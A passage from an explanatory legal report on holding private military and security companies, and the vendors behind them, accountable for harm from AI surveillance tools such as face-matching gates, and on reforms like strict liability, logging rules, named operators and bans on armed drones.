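*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026), a law review article about human contractors, argues that the effective control test doesn't fit modern relations between states and PMSCs. It proposes reading Article 5 so that a state answers for a PMSC whenever it hires the company to perform functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. Victims would then not need to find out who gave an order or set a threshold. But Article 5 requires the state's law to confer the authority, which a secret contract may not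 do. States also disagree about which functions belong to them alone. Fighting a war is plainly one, but guarding a mine isn't, so the proposal would do little for a worker harmed at a mine's gate.

Even when a firm's acts are attributed to a state, the victim often can't bring the claim. A foreign worker may have to persuade their own government to take it up. Other victims depend on a human rights court or committee, usually after trying the national courts. European human rights law also lets people complain that a state failed to protect them from a private firm, even if the firm's acts aren't attributed to the state.

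### What the Montreux Document restates

In September 2008, a year after the Nisour Square shootings, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had promoted. About 60 states now support it. It is soft law, meaning it sets standards but is not binding. The first part restates existing duties and the second lists 73 good practices. The states wrote it for armed conflict, although they said the good practices could be useful elsewhere.

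The document divides states by their connection to the company:

- A contracting state hires the company. It keeps its own legal duties when it outsources work, and it can't hand over jobs that humanitarian law reserves for its officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It owes reparation for violations that the law attributes to it.
- A territorial state is where the company works. The good practices advise it to license companies, check their records and limit the weapons they carry.
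- A home state is where the company is registered or, if its management is elsewhere, where it is managed. The good practices advise it to authorise the export of security services and penalise companies that break the conditions.

All three must do what they can to make companies respect humanitarian law, and must prosecute or extradite people who commit the gravest war crimes. The document also says that a contract doesn't by itself make a state responsible for the company it hires. It advises governments to make sure, when they negotiate contractors' legal status abroad, that some court can deal with misconduct. In Iraq, Order 17 had left that to the contractors' home states.

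The Montreux Document doesn't mention AI, but some of its advice would apply to a face-matching gate at a military base. It advises states that hire private military and security companies to consider a company's past conduct, its training and its ability to pay for harm, and to write standards into the contract. An army following that advice could ask how often the company's gates had locked out the wrong person, and require someone to review each match. Less of the advice would apply to a vendor that only sells the gate, because the document defines these companies by the military or security services they provide.

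Robin van der Lugt, quoted in Geneva Academy's *New publication examines the effects of private military and security companies*, argues that the Montreux Document and the industry's code assume that companies compete for customers, and fail to address those that serve a state's geopolitical strategy. Russia's Wagner Group is an example. President Putin said in 2023 that the state had fully financed it, so a threat to its reputation with other clients would hardly have restrained it.

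### The industry's code and its association

The Montreux Document addresses states. In November 2010, 58 companies signed a parallel text for firms, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code says it creates no legal obligations beyond the ones companies already have.

Its rules require guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid using force, and any force must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. Guards may fire at people only in defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Companies may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically hired them to do so and their staff are trained in the relevant law.

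Under a separate rule, guards may themselves seize and hold a person only to stop an imminent threat of violence, or after that person has attacked or committed a crime against the staff, clients or property they protect. They must then hand the person over to the authorities as soon as possible. The worker in the gate example had posed no such threat and committed no such crime. The rule makes no exception for an honest mistake, so the guard broke the code by seizing the worker, regardless of the alert. The code is stricter than English criminal law on this point.

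Companies must report incidents in which their staff use force or someone is hurt. They must also run a fair, accessible complaints procedure open to outsiders, and have enough money or insurance to cover foreseeable injury claims. The insurance rule would matter most to the worker if the security company went bankrupt.

ICoCA began overseeing the code in 2013. Its members are governments, companies and civil society groups, and each of the three groups holds four of the 12 board seats. To become certified, a company needs an independent auditor to confirm that it meets a recognised management standard, such as the American standard PSC.1 or the international ISO 18788. ICoCA then checks the company against the code's human rights requirements. The auditors examine policies, training and records, but they don't measure how often a face-matching system is wrong.

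ICoCA monitors companies through their own reports, public information and visits to their work sites. Anyone who says that a breach of the code harmed them can complain to ICoCA. It may first send the person to the company's own complaints procedure, and can offer mediation if that procedure is unfair or inaccessible. The board can suspend or expel a company that won't cooperate or correct a breach, but ICoCA can't order the company to pay compensation. *AI Broke the Code*, legal scholar Lubin's contribution to a 2025 online symposium, argues that ICoCA's main weaknesses are that it can't compel anyone to produce evidence and can't issue binding decisions.

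The worker could therefore use ICoCA to put pressure on the security company, but would still need a court to get the gate's logs. ICoCA's technology study includes complaint handling among the association's tasks but gives no count of complaints, suspensions or expulsions. No company appears to have lost its membership over an AI system.

Few companies take part. ICoCA had 154 members and affiliates in 2024, up from 92 two years earlier, while South Africa alone has more than 10,000 registered security businesses. Lubin writes that the number of participating companies and states has declined significantly. For companies, that may be true despite ICoCA's growth, because more than 700 had signed the code by 2013, when signing brought no monitoring, and most never joined the association.

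### Does the code already cover AI?

ICoCA's 2025 study, written by its adviser Vincent Bernard, argues that it does. It drew on field missions and on interviews and workshops in 2024 with more than 50 experts, security companies and civil society groups. Twenty experts then discussed the recommendations in Geneva in March 2025. The Swiss and British governments, both members of ICoCA, paid for the research. The study describes the industry's practices and concerns well, but it doesn't test whether the code prevents harm.

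The study also found that all member companies advertised at least one digital service on their websites in 2024, up from 68.5% in 2022. This is weak evidence of AI use, because a vehicle-tracking app or a remotely monitored camera counted as a digital service.

The code arguably covers AI for three reasons. First, its list of security services, which includes guarding, searching and detaining people, is explicitly incomplete. Second, it regulates services rather than equipment, so a company remains responsible for any new method it uses. For example, a guard who stops a person because of an AI alert is still apprehending someone. Third, some of its general rules are directly relevant to surveillance. Article 21 requires respect for privacy and free expression, and Article 25 requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that their services don't help others violate human rights.

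Article 25 would matter when a company's information leads someone else to use force. In 2020 *The Guardian* reported that Frontex, the EU's border agency, had hired private companies to fly drones that spotted migrants' boats in the Mediterranean. According to the study, Libya's coast guard received footage, intercepted boats and forced people back to Libya, where they allegedly faced arbitrary detention. Under Article 25, a drone company that had joined ICoCA would have to consider how the coast guard used its footage, even though its own staff used no force.

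The study applies the same reasoning to technology firms, since the code's definition doesn't depend on what a company calls itself. The study names Facewatch as a technology company that provides security services. By the same logic, Omnilert's employees perform a security service when they review images of suspected guns, but a business that only sells or installs cameras probably doesn't.

The code's duties apply only to companies that join, even if others fall within the definition. Facewatch wasn't a member when the study appeared. The study raises the question of whether governance should extend to producers of security technology, and recommends creating a way for them to join.

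Its practical advice comes largely from a toolkit that ICoCA produced with ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation. The toolkit advises companies to collect only the data they need, tell people about surveillance, and regularly assess its effects on human rights. Companies should also test AI for bias, including after updates. They should keep people in charge of critical decisions and say who must review what the AI recommends. The mine had no such reviewer at its gate. Both staff and outsiders should have a way to complain. But the toolkit is guidance, and ICoCA still has to turn it into measures that its monitors can check.

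The study's best example is the Geita Gold Mine in Tanzania. Before 2014 the mine relied heavily on police and the threat of force, and violent incidents were reportedly common. The managers then installed towers with thermal cameras that have a range of up to 10 kilometres, and reduced foot patrols. With no wall or fence, they agreed the boundary with local communities, trained rapid-response teams and involved community police in logging intrusions. The study reports that community relations improved markedly and that collusion, meaning insiders helping thieves, is now the main challenge.

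The mine changed its cameras, training and dealings with its neighbours at the same time, so the cameras' share of the improvement is unknown. The study gives no injury figures from before and after the changes. It also warns that watching people from a distance can make guards less sympathetic towards them. The Geita case still suggests that a mine can use surveillance to keep guards and intruders apart, whereas the system in the gate example brought them together.

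### Has AI outgrown the code?

Lubin argues that it has, and proposes changes. The code should define security services by their effects, because cloud providers, satellite operators and data centres now help to run surveillance and targeting without guarding anyone. It should also impose duties on firms when they design a system. Article 25 mainly covers how customers use a product, but engineers may have decided much of what it will do, and whether anyone can audit it, long before then. Lubin also thinks the human rights and humanitarian law that the code relies on is unclear about data, privacy and automated decisions in war.

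Lubin finds a basis for the second change in the existing text. Article 25 also says that a company's goods and services must not derive from human rights violations. If a company trained a face-matching model on unlawfully gathered pictures, the code might already require it to delete the model. The FTC's order required something similar of Rite Aid, but the FTC could enforce that order in court.

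ICoCA's own experts accepted much of this criticism. According to ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance*, a report on the March 2025 workshop, the definition of security services may be too narrow because it doesn't mention businesses such as app developers and cloud providers and leaves out most of a product's development. The participants thought fairly small amendments could be a good start, but questioned whether changing the code to force technology companies into it would work. They also suggested requiring members to review the legality of new weapons, methods and technologies before using them, according to the 2025 study. States that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already have a similar duty for new weapons.

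The two sides are partly talking about different firms. What the security company's guard did at the mine already breaks the code's rules, so the deployer needs no new definition. The rules are much weaker on the vendor, which may never have visited the mine and may have caused the error by training its matcher on too few faces like the worker's. The distinction between deployer and vendor is also becoming less clear. *From Drones to Data*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes PMSCs that combine drones, electronic warfare and data services into ready-to-use packages.

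ICoCA and Lubin also disagree about Article 23 of the code, which says companies can't use contracts, superior orders or emergencies to justify certain conduct. ICoCA reads it as ruling out these excuses for any departure from the code, while Lubin reads it as ruling them out only for serious wrongs such as crimes. Lubin's reading fits the text better, because the article refers back to the conduct banned in Article 22. So if an army orders a contractor to act on matches nobody has reviewed, Article 23 would not clearly stop the contractor from obeying.

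### The UN's draft instrument

A treaty could require states to regulate companies that never join a voluntary association. In 2011 UN experts on mercenaries proposed a convention that defined security services to include developing and implementing "informational security measures", but states didn't adopt it.

In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to draft international rules on private military and security companies. Its mandate left the nature of those rules open (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). *The Business of Security* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reports that after six sessions the group still hadn't decided whether the text would bind states, and that major differences remained over issues including jurisdiction. Western governments, which host many large security companies, have generally preferred a non-binding text, while many African and Latin American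 governments want a treaty. The Council's last renewal before 2026 extended the group's mandate to October 2026.

Jurisdiction would matter most to the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs or an injured mine worker abroad. A treaty that required home states to hear their claims could replace some of what the US Supreme Court took away in *Cisco*, while a declaration could only encourage governments to hear them.

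The group worked from a revised fourth draft at its sixth session in April 2025, according to ICoCA's *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies*. Lubin notes that this version would prohibit states from outsourcing combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions also covered intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. The change matters for AI because firms have automated surveillance much more than combat or detention. Under the narrower list, a state could hire a company to run AI surveillance along a border, but not to detain the people it found.

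The fifth draft has drawn criticism about weapons and privacy. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025) compares the draft with existing international law. According to the Geneva Academy's summary, *New working paper identifies regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument*, the comparison found several critical shortcomings and a need for stronger standards on the spread of weapons through private military and security companies.

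The working group discussed a revised fifth draft at its seventh session. Privacy International, a British campaign group, proposed adding the right to privacy throughout the text because PMSCs increasingly use surveillance technology (Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*). These changes would add little for British and EU shoppers, who already have data protection rights, but could matter more to a worker at a mine elsewhere. Only 66% of countries had data protection laws similar to the EU's in 2021, according to a count that ICoCA cites.

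In September 2026 a separate UN body, the expert working group on mercenaries, warned that rapid advances in AI threaten accountability (Nowzari, 2026, *UN experts warn technology advances threaten accountability in mercenary activity*).

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave government experts until the end of 2028 to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). Before that decision, Russia had refused to accept even the word "negotiate" (Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026)). The talks are held under a convention that binds states and applies to armed conflict, so a new instrument would affect a contractor in a war only through its government's duties, and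 wouldn't cover security at a shop or a mine in peacetime.

### What soft law has achieved

Soft law has had its clearest effect where a buyer or a legislature has made it compulsory. Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies based in Switzerland that provide security services abroad to join the code and to report their planned work to the authorities, who can prohibit it.

Large buyers have set similar conditions. The US Defense Department requires security contractors abroad to follow PSC.1 or its ISO equivalent. In 2013 the State Department said it would require companies bidding to protect its diplomats to belong to ICoCA. The UN's guidelines on hiring armed guards require companies to have joined the code. These conditions give companies a commercial reason to join. Lubin quotes a description of procurement as a way for the state to re-enter a field that private contracts had taken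 over.

Voluntary codes cover only a small part of the security market, mostly armed guards in dangerous places. British supermarkets that scan faces don't require their suppliers to belong to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), and neither do most private clients. A buyer that requires certification learns that the company has procedures, but not whether its software works. There is little evidence either way on whether certified companies injure fewer people.

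For a mine, the lender may matter more than the government. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to businesses, requires its clients to assess the risks their guards create, limit force to proportionate defence, and give nearby communities a way to complain. These standards bind borrowers because they are part of the loan agreement, and people who say a project harmed them can complain to the lender's watchdog. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which oil and mining companies have used since 2000, likewise advise companies to write the Principles into their contracts with guards. None of these standards was written for AI, but a duty to assess risks covers a gate that dispatches guards automatically.

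No court appears to have held a security company liable for breaking the code, and the code's statement that it creates no new liability would make such a ruling difficult. A judge could still use the code as evidence of what a careful company does. For example, a security company that had promised to keep people in charge of critical AI decisions and then removed the human reviewer would struggle to argue that nobody in the industry thought review was necessary.

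Public promises can also create liability. In 2002 California's highest court let a campaigner sue Nike for allegedly making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A company that advertised its ICoCA membership while ignoring the code might face a similar claim. In England, Zambian villagers suing Vedanta could rely partly on its public statements about supervising its mines.

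Suppose the mine in the gate example is in England and its contract with the security company requires compliance with the code. After the guard breaks the worker's arm, the mine can end the contract, or claim damages if the breach cost it money. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the worker could also enforce the clause if the contract says so or if the clause was meant to benefit people like them. Companies routinely exclude such claims in their contracts, but the mine could choose not to.

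## Which reforms would close which gaps?

The worker at the mine may get nothing because records are missing, the firms blame each other, the security company is bankrupt or a court won't hear the case. Voluntary codes do little about this, because they bind only the firms that join. Lawmakers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed several binding reforms, each of which would fix only some of these failures.

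### Strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took proper care. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended this for operators of new digital technologies that work outside private settings and can typically cause serious harm. The European Parliament called for a similar rule in October 2020. A firm operating a high-risk AI system would have owed up to €2 million for a death or injury, and couldn't have defended itself by showing that it had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. The Commission proposed the milder AI Liability Directive instead and later withdrew it.

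The rule mainly prevents firms from shifting blame. The worker would claim against the security company, which could then pursue the mine and the vendor at its own expense. The worker would have to prove that the gate made a mistake and that the mistake caused the injury, but not that anyone set the threshold carelessly.

Strict liability also affects whether a firm uses a system at all, as the economist Steven Shavell argued about accident law in 1980. Suppose the gate saves the mine £6,000 a year compared with a guard who checks passes and makes no mistakes, but it wrongly locks 100 times a year, costing a worker £100 in pay each time. If the mine runs the gate carefully, it owes nothing under negligence law, so it saves £6,000 while its workers lose £10,000. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would go back to checking passes.

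Firms might also give up useful systems, because some of the benefits go to other people, such as customers who avoid an assault. But the Foodstuffs trial suggests that firms could afford the cost. If the company had owed NZ$1,000 for each of the nine wrongful approaches that the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry found, it would have paid NZ$9,000 for seven months in 25 shops. Even if all 104 unclear alerts had also led to wrongful approaches, it would have paid NZ$113,000.

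Strict liability doesn't help people whose loss the law doesn't recognize, such as a shopper who is wrongly sent home. A statute would have to set a sum for that loss. Since 2005, for example, EU law has required airlines to pay passengers they turn away from overbooked flights a fixed sum, which started at €250 for short trips.

Legislators have imposed strict liability for other machines. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 would probably have made the owner of the mine's drone pay without proof of carelessness if the drone had fallen on the worker. The Act doesn't apply because the drone only followed the worker. The EU's new product liability rules also impose strict liability, but on makers rather than users. No country appears to have imposed strict liability specifically on firms that use AI for security.

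### War torts

Volvo and other large companies intend to voluntarily accept strict liability for self-driving cars, according to an article about the philosopher Peter Asaro by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Asaro contrasts this with war, where an army could sue the supplier of a bad product but there is no real liability towards the victims.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2015) proposed a remedy for those victims. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself, might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody could be convicted under existing international law in such a case. She would therefore add a system modelled on tort law, which makes people pay for accidents as well as deliberate wrongs. States would be strictly liable,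 so victims wouldn't need to find out who had programmed or deployed the weapon. Criminal courts would still try anyone who used one to commit a war crime on purpose.

The proposal would close only part of the gap left by government immunity. The farmer whom a guard hurt outside the military base had no right to payment from anyone, and would still have none under Crootof's scheme, because the guard used the force and the software only sent him. To cover such cases, a state would have to accept liability for harm caused by bad alerts as well as by autonomous weapons.

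Other scholars doubt that the gap in criminal law is so wide. Bo (2025), though not replying directly to Crootof, disputes that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, whether or not AI caused them. If courts can convict the people responsible, one reason for war torts becomes weaker. But a conviction doesn't compensate victims, and Crootof proposed war torts as an addition to criminal law.

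A more practical objection is that states would have to agree to pay. They have struggled even to decide whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. The closest precedent is the condolence money that American commanders paid in Iraq and Afghanistan, usually up to $2,500 for a death, without admitting fault. Those payments show that a state can compensate civilians without a trial, but they were small and discretionary, and a family that received nothing couldn't sue for them. War torts as Crootof described them remain a proposal.

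### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A victim who wins damages against a firm that cannot pay them is left without compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots and a fund for victims not covered by any policy. The 2019 expert group supported both ideas for some technologies.

Most insurance policies used to leave AI unmentioned, so ordinary cover might apply, but insurers now more often exclude it, according to the law firm Fenwick. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US insurance agents' association Big I, describes one of Verisk's optional forms, which excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. In standard American policies, that last category includes false arrest and detention.

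The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", so an insurer could argue that a face matcher's alert is a response. Courts usually read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the argument might well fail, but the injured person would have to wait for the lawsuit to end.

Insurers are using these AI exclusions more and more. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who says insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms already contain them. A shop's cyber or technology policies may still cover privacy claims about biometrics, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).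 Those policies rarely cover physical injuries, such as a broken arm. Few insurers seem to have taken the more useful step of making cover depend on precautions, such as having a person review each match.

A law that only required guard companies to hold liability insurance would achieve little, because the policy could exclude assault and AI. British motor law avoids this problem by preventing insurers from using certain exclusions against an injured third party. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from its customer. A similar rule for the security company would have protected both the worker and the mine when the company went bankrupt.

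Insurers exclude AI because they can't price a risk with almost no record of past losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet. That reason is fair for software that writes legal advice or company accounts but weaker for guarding, because insurers have decades of claims about guards who hurt people, and a false alert mostly changes how often a guard confronts the wrong person. A cap on the required cover would limit the uncertainty. Clients would pay for the cover through higher fees, and small guard companies might have to close.

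A fund can compensate people when no insurance policy does. Since 1946, British motor insurers have financed the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. New Zealand's public accident scheme, which began in 1974, covers much more. It pays for treatment and 80% of lost earnings after almost any injury, including an assault, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation. If the mine were in New Zealand, the worker would get money quickly without proving anything about the gate. But nobody would have to explain why it locked, and the security company would have less reason to fix it. The British model gives those responsible more reason to prevent harm, because the Bureau can seek repayment from the driver. Neither fund pays for wrongful exclusion.

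### Logs, disclosure and lost records

The 2019 expert group also proposed that makers build recording into their products. If a firm had no record or wouldn't show it to the victim, the court would presume whatever fact the record should have proved, unless the firm could prove otherwise. This would help the worker prove what happened and make it harder for several firms to blame each other.

In the gate example, one log file wouldn't be enough. To find out who set the threshold, who saw the alert and who sent the guard, the worker's lawyer would need:

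- the history of the match threshold, with each value, the date, the person who changed it and whoever approved the change, plus the vendor's default setting and the software version in use that morning
- the watchlist entry, including the banned man's photograph, its age, who added it and any earlier false locks it had caused
- the picture that the gate took of the worker, the match score and the time the gate locked
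- a list of the phones and screens that received the alert, what they displayed, who had logged in, and whether anyone opened, confirmed or cancelled it
- the rule that sent the guard automatically, who had switched it on, the exact message he received and when he read it
- the drone's route and video, the guard's radio traffic and his report

The fourth item matters because in Baltimore County, staff had cancelled the gun alert but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation. A log of opened messages would have shown that the principal missed it, whereas a log of sent messages would have shown only that it was sent.

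When software sends a guard, the person to identify is whoever switched on automatic dispatch, perhaps two years earlier. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for six months, which could easily be too short to cover that decision. A better rule would require firms to keep a record of each setting for as long as it applies and for some years afterwards. The log must also identify individuals. If three supervisors share one password, it will show only that "control room 1" changed the threshold. The gate, the drone and the dispatch software may come from different suppliers, so their clocks must be synchronised, or the order of events will be in dispute.

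Keeping more records about everyone would harm privacy and undo the quick deletion that helped persuade an Australian tribunal to accept Bunnings' system and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner to accept the Foodstuffs trial. But the firm needs to log faces only when the gate raises an alert. On the earlier figures, workers pass this gate 500,000 times a year and it wrongly locks about 100 times. The firm could keep records of those 100 errors and any correct matches, and only count the other passes.

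Courts have long drawn conclusions from evidence that a party withholds. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality. But since 2015, American federal courts have let jurors infer that lost electronic data was unfavourable to a party only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A security company whose cameras overwrite footage every month would usually avoid that inference.

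A presumption needn't be severe if it covers only what the missing record would have shown, though firms will object that it punishes honest accidents. If the company lost the dispatch record, the court would presume that nobody had reviewed the match, but not that the guard used too much force.

A 2020 Colorado law takes a similar approach with police. If an officer fails to switch on a body camera when required, or tampers with the footage, a civil court may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. There is little evidence yet on how much this has changed the outcome of cases. The European duties for AI logs and product evidence are too new to have been tested.

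### A named responsible operator

Self-driving cars raise the same problem as the mine, since several firms shape what the car does and the person nearest to it may control nothing. The Law Commissions of the United Kingdom proposed a solution in 2022, and Parliament adopted most of it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone can use it as one. A company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators can fine these firms, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

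The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the law moves responsibility from the nearest person towards the firm that designed the car's behaviour.

At the mine, the vendor would answer for the matcher, and the security company would need a licence to run an unsupervised gate. The guard wouldn't answer for the false match, but he would still answer for the injury to the arm, because he chose to use force. Britain has had a similar supervision rule for guard dogs since 1975. A handler must be on the premises and in control of the dog unless it is secured.

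A licence would be expensive to administer because a regulator would have to work out an acceptable error rate separately for gates, shops and gun detectors. Parliament could require self-driving cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers because everyone has some idea of what that means. There is no agreement on how many of 2,000 workers a careful gatekeeper would wrongly turn away in a year.

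The person a firm names should be senior, because otherwise the firm might choose a junior employee who can take the blame but can't change anything. British financial regulators already hold individual senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. After a botched computer migration locked customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to oversee the supplier properly. The fine held a named executive responsible for software that another company ran. It didn't compensate any customers, though, and such fines have been rare.

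The government intended to bring the whole Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know whether the Act works. Nobody has applied it to security.

### Bans on armed robots and drones

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) said that no laws protect American residents from police who enforce the law with armed drones and robots. The group's proposals concern police. In June, EFF argued that a ban must cover both drones and robots, stop them from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray or tasers, and keep cities from buying armed ones. It complained that whether police drones carry weapons currently depends on companies' own ethics. The chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police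 drones, had just said it was misguided for the company to ban customers from using them in particular ways.

A ban that covers only police would not apply to Mithril Defense, a private company that has already gone further. It sells Campus Guardian Angel, a system of drones that wait in boxes on school ceilings. A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, and a remote human pilot then flies a drone at the attacker. According to Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster*, the drone can use pepper gel, strobe lights and sirens, or ram the person at up to 60 miles an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado would get the drones. Mithril's chief executive, Marston, acknowledged to DroneLife (2025) that many questions about liability were still open. The drones had not yet been used against a real gunman,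 and EFF warns that they could hurt bystanders or draw gunfire towards fleeing students.

Several measures bind only public bodies. In 2022, San Francisco barred its police from using robots for deadly force. North Dakota's law on police drones started as a complete ban on weapons, but a lobbyist got it changed to allow "less lethal" ones, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) reports that Atlanta's proposed HALT Act would stop the city from buying or accepting armed AI systems. None of these would prevent a mine from buying an armed drone, and the ACLU also describes a South African company that promoted a drone with guns firing plastic munitions to mining firms facing strikes.

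Other measures apply to everyone. A 2018 federal law bans flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the aviation regulator, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation (FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019)). The law covers weapons that can kill or seriously injure, so it may not cover pepper gel. It doesn't apply to robots on the ground, and the agency generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings.

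The broadest proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which would make it a crime for "any person" knowingly to make, sell, possess or operate a robot or drone with a weapon, including chemical irritants, punishable by at least 18 months in prison. It would also ban using a robot to restrain someone. Victims could sue and recover their legal fees. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives or to destroy property when life is in danger, and defence contractors would be exempt. The House passed the bill 155 to one in May 2026, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that its supporters wanted to act before a tragedy. But the legislature's formal session ended without a Senate vote, and the bill was still in a Senate committee at the end of August (LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026)).

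New York State Senate's *S. 3133* (2025) has a similar scope, with civil penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Its clause on private lawsuits lists only agencies and individuals as defendants, so a victim might not be able to use it against a security company. California's legislature unanimously passed a ban in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because it would have limited useful police robots, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) notes that the bill had no exception for law enforcement.

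Newsom's objection has some force for police, who have a duty to confront dangerous people and might use a robot instead of a gun. It has much less force for a mine or a shop, which can call the police. Another objection is that nobody can define a robot, and *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) quotes scholars who think there is no good legal definition. The Massachusetts bill deals with this by describing a device that moves and operates at a distance from whoever controls it. Read literally, that description might include an automatic door, so a shop that knowingly used one to trap a suspect could be committing an offence.

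The industry has shown some support. Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their machines, and Boston Dynamics later testified in favor of the Massachusetts legislation. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the existing rules have prevented injuries. Those rules wouldn't have helped at the mine, where the drone was unarmed and a man broke the worker's arm.

### Which failure each reform addresses

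| Reform | Missing proof | Shifted blame | No guilty mind | Immunity | No court | Empty remedy | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for deployers | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | For aircraft, not AI security |
| Compulsory insurance | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for money | For cars and some guard companies |
| Compensation fund | Yes, if it needs no proof of fault | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for money | For cars; for all accidents in New Zealand |
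| Logs and presumptions | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | For police cameras in Colorado |
| Named operator | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | In banking; not yet for cars |
| Ban on armed robots | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Federal drone rule; some police |
| War torts | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for money | No |

A ban helps with the guilty mind because knowingly operating an armed robot would itself be a crime, whatever the operator thought about the person it hurt. The "partly" entries for courts depend on the victim being able to apply to a fund or tribunal instead. Otherwise, someone hurt abroad needs a law requiring the firm's home country to hear the claim, and governments are still arguing about that requirement in the UN talks.

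None of these reforms would take pictures off a watchlist for causing false alerts. The Rite Aid order required the company to delete pictures linked to two or more false alerts, and a legislature could require the same of every deployer.
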